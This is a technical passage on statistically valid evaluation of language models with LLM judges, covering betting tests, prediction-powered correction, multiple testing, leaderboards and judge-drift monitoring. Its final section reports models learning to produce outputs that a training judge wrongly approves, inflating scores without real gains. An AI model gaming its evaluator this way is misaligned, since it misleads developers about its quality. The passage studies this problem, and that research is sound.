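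The EVOUNA dataset contains answers from five question-answering systems, which human annotators marked as correct or incorrect. Zhou and colleagues compared four pairs of these systems, such as GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, on 3,019 questions from one source and 1,938 from another. Their judge combined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, was given the reference answers and agreed with the annotators 95.1% of the time. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 cases. The other methods that used the judge needed on average 1.28 to 2.75 times as many labels as SOLD, and uniform labelling without a judge needed 2.39 times as many.

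The choice of method mattered less in the four EVOUNA cases where the update was a real improvement. The gain exceeded the tolerance by only 0.008 to 0.024, and labelling every question where the answers differed would have taken 1.94 times as many labels as SOLD. No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 runs on the two datasets.

### When the judge's confidence is wrong

SOLD's limit on wrong decisions holds even when the judge's probabilities are wrong, but such errors can increase the number of labels it needs. Zhou and colleagues repeated the simulations with eight kinds of error, including overconfidence, underconfidence and a bias towards one version. They also tried refitting, which corrects the judge's probabilities using the labels collected so far. With the most overconfident judge, SOLD needed 1.95 times as many labels without refitting as with it. The ratio was 2.36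 when the judge favored the old version and the two versions' final answers differed on every prompt.

With refitting, SOLD needed the fewest labels in 189 of 320 settings and came within 5% of the fewest in 254. It did less well when the judge was confidently wrong about 5% of the prompts on which exactly one version was right. In that case, an older design, which chooses prompts to maximize the power of a comparison between two models, needed up to 12% fewer labels in total. Only 11 of 384,000 runs ended in a wrong decision, and none of those used SOLD with refitting.

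Refitting cut the number of labels SOLD used by 14% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude's probabilities were underconfident, but raised it by 6% on EVOUNA.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A team that wants to estimate one model's risk, rather than make a decision, can keep labelling until its confidence interval is narrow enough, but only if the interval stays valid under repeated checks. *CELEUS* simulated an earlier method, Cer-Eval, which uses the same labels to group the questions and calculate the interval. When Cer-Eval stopped at the desired width, its 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time. The *CELEUS* intervals, which come from a betting test, missed it 2.1% of the time.

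*CELEUS* covers both the average loss on a fixed pool of questions and the risk in the population behind the pool. It never labels a question twice, and it keeps each remaining question's chance of selection above a minimum. For the population risk, it widens the interval on each side by

√[ log(2/δ₂) / (2N) ],

where N is here the size of the whole pool and δ₂ is the part of the error probability set aside for this step. With δ₂ = 0.025, this adds less than 0.01 to the total width for a pool of 115,700 questions. For a pool of 1,000 it adds 0.094, so the interval could never be as narrow as 0.05, even if humans labelled everything.

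On three benchmarks with large pools, *CELEUS* reached an interval width of 0.05 with 54–62% fewer labels than a standard betting interval with uniform labelling and no judge. On MMLU, another set of exam questions, it needed 3,242 labels instead of 8,144. But a version of *CELEUS* with no judge and equal probabilities already needed 37–46% fewer labels than the standard interval. Adding small language models as judges and choosing which questions to label cut the number of labels by a further 18–37% from that version. Choosing the questions on its own reduced the variance of each observation by 5–27%.

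Hsu and Shekhar build their intervals for benchmark accuracy using earlier models' records on the same questions instead of a judge. In their simulations, no labelling rule was best everywhere, and uniform labelling was competitive throughout with a betting test. A rule designed to make the test's betting wealth grow quickly did much worse than uniform labelling, even when given the true chance of a correct answer to each question. They attribute this to the rarely labelled questions, which force the bets to stay small. A second version of their interval, based on likelihood ratios, suffered less from rare labels but more from bad predictions.

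Gao and colleagues estimate the average human label in a population when answers arrive one at a time, and their interval also stays valid however often it is checked. They use past labels to estimate how uncertain the human label is for each kind of answer, then choose which answers to label using Neyman allocation with a minimum labelling probability. On votes from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 labels for an interval of width 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

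Neyman allocation can work here because the minimum probability keeps any single correction from becoming huge. The limit on the bet also matters less than in a test with a wide gap, because narrowing an interval requires ruling out values close to the estimate, and the best bets against those values are small.

### Is a fixed labelling rate just as good?

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) questions whether a judge's uncertainty should guide labelling. Its theory concerns rules that set the labelling probability p before seeing the current answer. Under these rules, the only part of the variance that depends on p is the average of (ℓ − f)² divided by p. This part is smallest when p is as high as the budget allows, so a learning rule that tries to reduce the variance settles on a constant rate. The result doesn't cover Neyman allocation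 or SOLD, which both use information about an answer before deciding whether to label it.

Their experiments on politeness ratings, wine reviews, a post-election survey and simulated data provide evidence against uncertainty-driven labelling. The learning rule quickly settled on a nearly constant labelling rate. Its intervals were about as narrow as those from a rule by Zrnic and Candès that mixes uncertainty-driven and uniform labelling, and slightly narrower on two of the four datasets. Both rules beat uniform labelling that used a fixed prediction model. The learning rule's advantage over that baseline probably came from updating the model as labels arrived, since its own labelling was nearly uniform.

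The variance formula predicts parity when the answers are about equally uncertain, as in the example with failure chances of 50% and 20%. Gao and colleagues simulated a case in which a fifth of the items were much more uncertain than the rest. Their method needed 620 labels to reach an interval width of 0.10, while Sfyraki and Wang's rule needed 1,121. Much of that gap comes from how the methods use the judge's scores. When Gao and colleagues kept their own interval and changed only the labelling rule, choosing items by learned uncertainty needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform labelling at a width of 0.06.

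The source of the uncertainty estimate also matters. In the same test, labelling the answers that the judges themselves were undecided about did no better than uniform labelling, and labelling the answers that several judges disagreed about did markedly worse. A judge can be unsure about answers people would agree on, and several judges can share a mistake.

Uniform labelling with the judge's correction is therefore a sensible starting point for a team with a few hundred labels and a judge of unknown quality. In SOLD's simulations, it needed only 4% more labels than SOLD when both used the least accurate judge, which was right 84.1% of the time, and 29% more when both used the most accurate. Choosing which answers to label becomes more attractive when the judge is very accurate and the team can wait for each label before choosing the next answer. The team can still use adaptive weighting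 in that case. Zhou and colleagues point out that the betting tests with different reliance weights in Park and colleagues' method all remain valid under SOLD's labelling rule, though they leave combining the two methods to future work.

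## What happens to the guarantee when many models are compared?

So far, δ has limited the chance of a false pass for a single model. If a team tests 25 candidates with δ = 0.1 each and all of them are unacceptable, it can expect up to 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 false passes. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. When the candidates share prompts, false passes tend to occur together, which usually lowers that chance. The expected number can still be 2.5, because expected values add up whether or not the tests are independent.

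A team that will deploy one of the candidates needs to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false pass.

### Choosing a setting as a series of tests

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a setting, such as a compression level, a prompt or a confidence threshold, as a multiple-testing problem. A team using the method lists the candidate settings before looking at the labels, then tests each one against the target α, with a correction that keeps the family-wise error rate at or below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes meets the target.

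Because this guarantee covers all the passing settings at once, the team can choose among them by any criterion. It can take the smallest model, or even the one with the lowest average loss on the labels used for the tests. The procedure recommends no setting if none passes.

*Learn then Test* uses p-values, and 1 divided by the wealth is a valid p-value, so betting tests can be used with it directly. The judge can also help here, and Farzaneh and Simeone build adaptive weighting into learn-then-test.

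### Bonferroni: a higher bar for everyone

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 25 candidates and δ = 0.1, each test gets 0.004, so the wealth must reach 250 instead of 10, as in the experiment with prompt templates. The chance of at least one false pass is at most the sum of the separate chances, 25 × 0.004 = 0.1. This holds under any dependence between the tests. (SOLD's tests for model updates have to reach 2/δ for the same reason.)

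Since log 250 is 2.4 times log 10, each good candidate needs about 2.4 times as many labels. With a target of 0.10, a model with a risk of 0.05 needs about 330 instead of 138. The number of labels grows slowly as more candidates are added, and 1,000 candidates would only quadruple the number needed for a single test. The same labels can score all 25 candidates if they are correct answers written by humans, but if humans grade the candidates' answers directly, each candidate needs its own grades.

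Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the candidates are nearly alike. With 25 almost identical models, the guarantee would hold or fail for all of them together, so the risk of an error is little higher than with one model, but Bonferroni still corrects for 25 separate risks.

### Fixed-sequence testing: an order instead of a penalty

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the candidates. The team orders the candidates before seeing the labels and tests the first one at the full δ, so that candidate needs a wealth of only 10 to pass. If it passes, the team tests the next one, also at the full δ. The team stops at the first candidate that does not pass and approves none of the candidates after it.

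This is safe because the team can't approve any unacceptable candidate without first approving the earliest unacceptable one in the order. The chance of approving that one is at most δ, no matter how many candidates follow. Einbinder and colleagues use the same argument for a team that works down a list of settings and stops when the upper confidence bound on the risk reaches α.

This method suits compressed models because they have a natural order by size. Risk tends to rise as the model shrinks, so testing from largest to smallest puts the likely passes first. If one fails, the smaller ones are probably worse. Prompt templates have no such order, since a prompt's length is a poor guide to its risk. Bonferroni, which Park and colleagues used for their templates, suits them better.

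A bad order reduces power but never breaks the guarantee. If an unacceptable candidate comes first, there is at least a 90% chance that no candidate passes, however good the other 24 are. A good candidate that misses the threshold by bad luck also prevents all later candidates from passing.

The team can't repair a bad order by sorting the candidates by their wealth, because it would then approve every candidate with a wealth of 10 or more. This is the uncorrected procedure that allows 2.5 false passes. The team can set aside some labels to choose the order, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do for settings with several dimensions. It could save those labels by sorting by the judge's average loss on prompts that play no part in the tests. A poor judge would then produce a poor order but wouldn't add false passes.

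*Learn then Test* also has a version with several starting points, which helps when nobody knows where in the list the good settings lie. With five starting points, each run down the list uses δ/5, so the wealth must reach 50, still far below 250.

### e-Benjamini-Hochberg: limiting the share of false passes

A team that wants a shortlist for further testing may tolerate a few bad candidates. It can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false passes among all passes (counted as zero if nothing passes). *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the standard method for this, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, to e-values and calls the result e-Benjamini-Hochberg, or e-BH.

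The team sorts the K candidates from highest to lowest wealth. It finds the largest k for which the k-th highest wealth is at least K/(kδ), and passes the top k candidates. With ten candidates and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 100 for the first, 50 for the second, about 33 for the third, and down to 10 for the tenth.

Suppose ten compressed versions, listed from largest to smallest, end with these wealths:

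| Version | Wealth | Bonferroni (100 or more) | Fixed sequence (10 or more, in order) | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 240 | pass | pass | pass |
| B | 90 | – | pass | pass |
| C | 130 | pass | pass | pass |
| D | 40 | – | pass | pass |
| E | 28 | – | pass | pass |
| F | 6 | – | stop | – |
| G | 22 | – | not tested | pass |
| H | 3 | – | not tested | – |
| I | 0.8 | – | not tested | – |
| J | 0.2 | – | not tested | – |

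The sixth-highest wealth is G's 22, above the threshold of 100/6, or 16.7. The seventh is F's 6, below the threshold of 100/7, or 14.3, and the last three also fall short. So e-BH passes six versions, while Bonferroni passes two and the fixed sequence passes five. If the team had started with the smallest version, the fixed sequence would have stopped immediately at J, whose wealth is 0.2.

The e-BH procedure keeps the expected share of false passes at or below δ. If m candidates pass, each has a wealth W of at least K/(mδ), so 1/m is at most δW/K. Each false pass adds 1/m to the share of false passes, so it adds at most δW/K. An unacceptable candidate has an expected wealth of at most 1, so if K₀ of the K candidates are unacceptable, the expected share is at most δK₀/K, which is at most δ.

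This argument only adds up expected values, so it holds under any dependence between the candidates, including dependence from sharing prompts and a judge. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs independent p-values or a particular form of positive dependence. Without either, its limit on the false discovery rate grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 3.8 for 25 candidates. However, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH's actual false discovery rate is often far below its limit, which reduces power.

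If all 25 candidates are unacceptable, any pass makes the share of false passes 100%, so e-BH passes one or more of them at most 10% of the time. When some candidates are good, its guarantee is weaker than family-wise control. For example, a procedure that always passes nine good models and one bad one has a false discovery rate of 10%. If the bad model is always the smallest, a team that deploys the smallest passing model deploys a bad one every time. Unlike e-BH, Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing keep their guarantee whichever passing candidate the team picks.

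### Which wealth counts when the team keeps checking?

A candidate can pass on the highest wealth it has ever had under Bonferroni or a fixed sequence, because Ville's inequality covers every look, but not under e-BH. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) describes the problem for two candidates. At δ = 0.1, e-BH passes a single candidate if its wealth is at least 20, or both if each has at least 10. Suppose the wealths are 12 and 8 today, and 8 and 12 after more labels. e-BH passes neither candidate at either time, but it would pass both if it used each one's highest wealth, which is 12.

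The guarantee no longer holds in general if the team counts each candidate's highest wealth, which would pass both candidates here. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed a case in which doing this raises the false discovery rate to about 1.08δ, slightly above the limit of δ. The team may instead stop betting on the first candidate when its wealth reaches 12 and keep that wealth, because it makes this decision without hindsight. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) states that e-BH keeps its limit at any stopping time, even one that depends on the data.

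Discounting the highest wealth also makes it safe to use. One discount replaces the highest wealth M with √M − 1, so a candidate's highest wealth has to reach 121 to count as 10. In a simulation with 200 hypotheses, discounts of this kind noticeably reduced power, while the undiscounted version happened to stay within the limit.

### Leaderboards that people check all the time

A leaderboard ranks models against one another instead of testing each against a target. With 20 models there are 380 statements of the form "A is better than B", and people read the ranking while results are still coming in. Two papers from September 2026 apply betting to this problem.

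*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives each model a set of possible ranks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains its model's true rank at every look, in finite samples and under any dependence between the models' scores. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets that the first will outscore the second on the next question. The method considers every possible ordering of the models, including ties. If an ordering is true, every bet that contradicts it is fair or unfavorable, so the average wealth of those bets is a valid e-value at every look. The method discards an ordering once this average reaches 1/δ and reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on. Three models have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut or an integer program.

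In a simulation with six equally accurate models and 200 looks at the accumulating data, ordinary rank intervals with a 5% error limit were wrong at least once in 30–51% of runs, depending on the statistical test used. The new method was wrong at least once in 1.6% of runs. Khosravi and Huo also tested the method on the results of 395 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, it had certified 86% of the true differences between pairs of models, but only 50% of those among the top twenty. On ARC-Challenge, it had certified none among the top twenty. Coarser questions need much less data. Determining whether each model belongs in the top three took 6.2% of the full MMLU evaluation, because most models could be dropped early.

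*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different source of chance. A model's answers vary from run to run, and so does its score on a fixed benchmark. The paper's method, BB-EDGE, repeats the whole benchmark and draws an arrow from one model to another once it has certified that the first has the higher expected score. If the runs are independent, the probability that it ever draws a false arrow is at most δ.

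Two models can have the same average score even though each is better on some questions. A gambler who bet more on the questions where the first model is stronger would make money even if that model were no better overall. BB-EDGE therefore groups questions that depend on one another, such as the turns of a dialogue, and bets on each group in proportion to its size. Gao, Zhang and colleagues prove that, among the stakes they consider, only proportional ones prevent this false profit.

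BB-EDGE corrects for many pairs with a method less strict than Bonferroni. A bet's wealth must reach 1/δ plus the total shortfall of all bets still below 1/δ. Ten models give 90 directed comparisons, so at δ = 0.05, where 1/δ = 20, Bonferroni requires a wealth of 90 × 20 = 1,800. If one direction of each pair has reached 20 and the other is near zero, BB-EDGE requires only about 20 + 45 × 20 = 920.

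The tests covered ten open models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, BB-EDGE certified 41 of the 45 model pairs after two complete runs, while the fastest comparable method needed six runs. Rankings from a single run differed from the 20-run ranking in 9 of 20 cases, and the differences were always among three closely matched models.

### Could judge labels enter a leaderboard?

On MT-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, an LLM judge (MiniMax-M3) rated the answers, and BB-EDGE used its ratings without correction. The guarantee therefore applies to the judge's expected ratings, not those of humans. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge scored the better model almost 13 points below the worse one, so more data would only increase such a method's statistical confidence in the wrong order.

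Corrected scores could solve this. Khosravi and Huo's validity proof requires only that each pair's wealth be a valid e-value at every look. If prompts are drawn independently, a team could therefore bet on the difference between two models' PPI-corrected scores, which on average equals the true difference whatever the judge's quality. With full reliance on the judge, this difference can range from −3 to 3 instead of −1 to 1, so the largest safe bet falls from 1 to 1/3. Adaptive weighting could again protect against a weak judge. Neither paper tries betting on corrected scores, and sampling from a fixed benchmark without repeating questions would require a modified bet.

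*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses human votes to correct an LLM judge. With human votes alone, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had possible ranks from 1 to 29. The paper's method, PP-Rank, handles platforms that choose which models to compare based on earlier votes. It divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would pick that pair, and learns how much to rely on the judge for each pair separately. In synthetic experiments, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But its guarantee is asymptotic and holds only at a single evaluation time chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a platform that publishes a new ranking after every batch of votes.

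## When does the guarantee not hold?

Some problems in an evaluation only make it harder for a good model to pass. Others can raise the false-pass rate far above δ without leaving any sign in the wealth.

### Problems that only cost labels

A bad judge doesn't raise the false-pass rate as long as fresh human labels correct it. Poor choices of bets, reliance weights or labelling probabilities don't raise the rate either, as long as those choices depend only on past labels.

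The cost can still be high. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. For each of the 56 pairs, they compared the labels needed for the error-rate correction with those needed for a plain human average. The judge saved labels in only 6 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its scores would have taken four times as many labels as ignoring it. (PPI with a well-chosen weight would waste fewer.)

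Changing the judge halfway through a test is also harmless if the same version scores each labelled answer and its block of judge-only answers, because the judge's average still cancels out. If an old version scored the blocks and a new one scores the labelled answers, the averages differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Prompts that don't represent use

Suppose a team tests a model on English questions, where its risk is 0.06. In use, 15% of the questions are in other languages, where the risk is 0.40. The real risk is 0.85 × 0.06 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.111, above the limit of 0.10. The test measures only the English risk of 0.06, so more labels only make the model more likely to pass. Questions that the model saw in training cause the same problem, because it answers them better than new ones.

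A team that knows how much of its traffic is missing from the test can allow for the worst case. With a risk limit of 0.10, if 5% of traffic is missing and the model fails on all of it, the risk on the tested traffic must be below (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 0.053. If 10% or more is missing, no test result can rule out a total risk above the limit.

The guarantee can also fail if the human-labelled prompts differ in kind from the judge-only prompts. Suppose the model's risk is 0.10, the limit is 0.08, and the 90% judge flags 18% of the answers to prompts like the labelled ones. The team takes its judge-only prompts from an easier source, where the judge flags 14%. With full reliance on the judge, the observations average 0.10 + 0.14 − 0.18 = 0.06, which is below the limit, so the model will eventually pass even though its risk is too high.

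Adaptive weighting doesn't protect against this, because the processes that rely most on the judge gain the most. The human-only test is unaffected. The team can avoid the problem by drawing a single pool of prompts and choosing at random which answers humans label.

### A judge tuned on the test labels

If a team puts its human-labelled answers into the judge's prompt as examples, the judge may repeat the human verdicts on them. The measured gap is then zero, and the PPI estimate is just the judge's raw average. With the lenient judge that catches 60% of failures, a model with a risk of 0.15 would again score about 0.107 and pass a limit of 0.12.

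Rewriting the judge's prompt until it agrees with the human labels also makes the correction too small. This can let bad models pass if the judge mostly misses failures. If it mostly raises false alarms, the only effect is that good models are less likely to pass.

The safest remedy is to tune the judge on labels not used in the test. During a betting test, the team can also safely use labels it has already bet on.

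### Human labels that are wrong or disputed

The guarantee applies to the risk as annotators measure it. If they miss a quarter of all failures and never flag a good answer, a model with a true risk of 0.13 has a measured risk of 0.0975, and a limit of 0.10 on the measured risk allows a true risk of up to 0.133. A team that is confident its annotators miss no more than a quarter of failures can restore the intended limit by betting against 0.075.

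Random slips usually have the opposite effect. If annotators accidentally reverse 5% of their verdicts, a model with a true risk of 0.06 appears to have a risk of 0.104. Good answers far outnumber failures, so most slips mark a good answer as a failure. The team then rejects a good model, which is wasteful but is not a false pass.

A judge can't reveal the annotators' mistakes. Choi and colleagues point out that comparing a judge with fallible humans measures its agreement with them, not its correctness. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will therefore look excellent. If the team knows the annotators' error rates, it can correct for them, but only under an additional independence assumption.

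When experts disagree, the team has to decide before the test whose verdict counts. It can define the loss as the share of a panel that calls the answer a failure, since a betting test works with any loss between 0 and 1. Asking one randomly chosen panel member about each answer estimates the same risk with fewer labels, but with more variance.

### A model or population that changes after the test

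A pass applies only to the model version and kind of prompts tested. If users start asking harder questions, the risk can rise above the limit without making the original decision a false pass.

When a team updates the model, it can reuse human-written reference answers but not human grades. Either way, it must measure the judge's gap again on the new version's answers.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows that an improvement can look like a loss if the judge's error rates differ even slightly between the two versions being compared. If the error rates are the same for both versions, and the judge does better than guessing, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small. But if the judge is 3 percentage points less sensitive to the new version's outputs, a real gain of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points. Estimating or bounding this bias requires human labels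 on outputs from both versions.

### Did the model change, or did the judge?

Many teams use an LLM judge to detect drops in quality after deployment. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies a monitor in which a cheap judge scores every answer and a strong judge scores a sample of them. The monitor treats the strong judge's scores as correct and uses betting tests to check whether the average score has fallen by more than 0.05 on any combination of topic and criterion, such as helpfulness on creative tasks. Nobody labels the new answers by hand, so if a provider's update makes the strong judge harsher, the product appears to have got worse.

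Li adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that humans have already rated. In the main set-up there are 200 anchors, and after every fifth new answer the current judge re-scores one of them, drawn at random. If the judge gives a score y and the human score is h, both between 0 and 1, the gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

which also lies between 0 and 1. Let g₀ be the average gap over all the anchors when monitoring begins. A second betting process multiplies its wealth by

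1 + λ(g₀ − g)

after each re-scored anchor, so it gains if the judge has become harsher. A matching process bets that the judge has become more lenient. If g₀ is 0.5, the bet is 1, and the judge gives 0.5 to an anchor that humans rated 0.75, then g is 0.375 and the first process grows by 12.5%.

While the judge stays the same, the expected gap is exactly g₀ and the bets are fair. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, because their answers and human ratings are fixed. Five criteria and two directions give ten processes, so each raises an alarm only when its wealth reaches 100, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 10%.

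A rule then combines the two kinds of alarm:

- If neither the main monitor nor the anchors raise an alarm, the verdict is that nothing has changed.
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of answers afterwards, the verdict is that the judge has changed. This waiting period is called the guard window.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay quiet throughout the guard window, the verdict is that the product has got worse.

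If only the anchors raise an alarm, the judge is again held responsible.

Li tested this on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant answers with human ratings, in streams of 1,200 answers with a change after the first 300. In one test, Li silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. Re-scoring the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers, or about 100 re-scored anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 answers, the change was detected in only 4 of 60 runs.

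The rule never identified the product as the cause in these runs, but that is weak evidence for the rule. The main monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge, which raises scores, can't trigger it.

A stricter scoring prompt for the same judge was a harder test, because it lowered most scores and did trigger the main monitor. The table shows the verdicts in 120 runs per row, including a simulated drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores:

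| Judge change | Anchors | Guard window | Blamed on the judge | Blamed on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 answers | 50 | 91 | 29 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 answers | 150 | 102 | 18 |
| Stricter prompt | 200, one every 5 answers | 300 | 110 | 10 |
| Simulated drop | 200, one every 5 answers | 50 | 120 | 0 |
| Simulated drop | 50, one every 20 answers | 50 | 22 | 98 |

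The rule gives wrong verdicts when the anchors react too slowly. In the last row, the main monitor usually raised its alarm about 300 answers before the anchors did, so the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in most runs. A longer guard window reduces such mistakes but delays the detection of a real regression. On a second dataset of summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores more, the anchors reacted sooner, and all 120 verdicts were correct with a window of 300.

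The guarantee covers only one of the two possible mistakes. If only the product gets worse, the rule attributes the change to the judge with a probability of at most 10%. The conclusion of *Who Drifted* claims a limit on the opposite mistake, attributing a change in the judge to the product, but the paper's propositions show only that that mistake becomes less likely with more anchors or a longer window.

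In half of the runs in the table, the product had also got worse. The rule is designed to attribute such cases to a change in the judge, and Li counts that as correct, so a real regression can stay hidden until the team recalibrates the judge. The anchors also measure only the average gap across all topics, so they can easily miss a judge that has changed only on coding questions, or one that is now harsher on some answers and more lenient on others.

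Ordinary monitoring did much worse. A common method runs a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps after every new observation. Repeated checking inflates the error rate, so this method raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, against 3% for the betting processes. Page-Hinkley, an older change-detection method, kept false alarms to 8% after calibration but detected the new Gemini version in only 8% of runs.

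### Rare, severe failures

If a wrong date and dangerous medical advice both count as a loss of 1, they raise the average loss by the same amount. A model with a risk of 0.01 might make only trivial mistakes, or it might give dangerous advice once in every hundred answers.

A team can define a separate loss that is 1 only for severe failures and give it a much lower limit. But a lower limit requires many more labels. With δ = 0.10, a model that never fails needs 22 labels to pass a limit of 0.10, 230 for a limit of 0.01 and 2,302 for a limit of 0.001. A judge saves few of these labels when failures are this rare.

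### Subgroups

A low average risk can also hide a group of users for whom the model performs badly. If the risk is 0.32 on a tenth of the prompts and 0.02 on the rest, the average is only 0.05. A team that knows which groups matter can test each one separately and correct for the number of tests, but often nobody knows in advance where the model performs badly.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor search for subgroups of prompts on which a model performs poorly. Their null hypothesis is that the model reaches a minimum accuracy q in every subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the prompts. After each label, the auditor may pick a new subgroup for any reason. The auditor then draws a random prompt from the current subgroup and bets that the model will fail on it. If the null hypothesis is true, no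 choice of subgroups can make the bets favorable to the auditor.

In the simplest version, a correct answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by (q − d)/q and a wrong answer multiplies it by (1 − q + d)/(1 − q), where d is how far below q the auditor expects the accuracy to be. With q = 0.9 and d = 0.3, these factors are 0.67 and 4. Two wrong answers and one correct answer then raise the wealth from 1 to 10.7, enough to reject the hypothesis at an error probability of 10%. Some of the audits by Zhou, Vossler and colleagues reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.

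Unlike δ, which limits the chance of passing a bad model, this test limits the chance of wrongly flagging a good one. An auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues therefore add a second test, whose null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a weak subgroup within a set budget and stay on such subgroups from then on. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the model passed this particular audit, which means very little if the audit was weak. The rejection certifies every subgroup only if the strategy is sure to find a weak one eventually, and even then only as the budget grows without bound.

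The team can't use the labels from such a search to estimate the average risk either, because the auditor deliberately looked for difficult cases. Unless the team knows how likely each case was to be selected, it needs a separate random sample.

### Single verdicts

PPI can estimate a model's risk accurately even if the judge is wrong on a third of the answers, but this is little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is correct. Selective judging addresses this problem by accepting a verdict only when the judge is confident enough.

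*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applies this to judges that choose the better of two responses. It accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence clears a threshold, which is set using human preferences so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the judge agrees with the human majority on at least a fraction 1 − α of the accepted verdicts. To find the threshold, the method uses fixed-sequence testing. It tests candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest, using an exact binomial upper bound on the disagreement rate among the verdicts that clear each candidate.

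The method measures confidence by prompting the judge several times, each time with example preferences from a different human annotator, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low when these simulated annotators disagree. If a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the method passes the comparison to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the method gives no verdict.

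A cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. It accepted 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Using GPT-4 for every comparison never met the target. Raising the target to 95% cut the cascade's accepted share to 28.9%.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* adapts the idea to factual questions and lets an uncertain judge search the web before abstaining. With an allowed error rate of 20%, this raised the share of accepted verdicts for one small judge from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The accepted verdicts stayed within the allowed error rate on average, but the "true" labels came from another LLM with access to reference answers.

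The proof in that paper covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments used the same labels to choose the best pair of thresholds from many. A Bonferroni correction for this search cut the share of accepted answers from 82% to 5%. The correction is far stricter than necessary, because neighboring thresholds accept almost the same answers, but the 82% result still lacks the full guarantee.

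The guarantee also holds only if the team recalibrates whenever the task, the tested model or the judge changes. But the error rates stayed within their limits when the web searches were repeated about three months later, even though more than half of the top three pages were different on average.

Confidence is harder to use when a judge must pick the best of many responses. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the link between higher confidence and better agreement weakened sharply as the number of responses rose from 5 to 20. They first narrow the responses to a shortlist that probably contains the human favorite, then choose from it or abstain. Their combined guarantee requires an assumption about confidence that they checked on data but did not prove.

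A selective guarantee doesn't show that a model is acceptable. The accepted answers tend to be the easier ones, so their failure rate can be far below the model's overall risk. Even if the team sends all the other answers to humans, wrong verdicts could move the overall average by up to 0.557 × 0.10 = 0.056 in the summaries example, which is too much for a risk limit of 0.10. The guarantee also doesn't cover each verdict separately, so the 10% that may be wrong could all concern the same kind of question.

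### Judges that share the training signal's biases

Developers often use an LLM judge to train a model or to choose between versions of it. The model can then learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly approves. If the same judge, or a related one, also scores the final outputs, its scores will overstate the improvement.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of AI systems described as self-improving. Only 60% evaluated the result on tasks that hadn't been used to select changes. Chen et al. argue that even new tasks aren't enough, because the final grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge used in development. They cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while a hidden check showed no gain in accuracy. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, describe a similar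 form of contamination that occurs when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share.

A related judge's scores don't always inflate the gain. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), judges from one model family scored an agent while the researchers improved its prompt. On 12 new tasks, the gain was 0.069 according to these judges and 0.129 according to a judge from another family.

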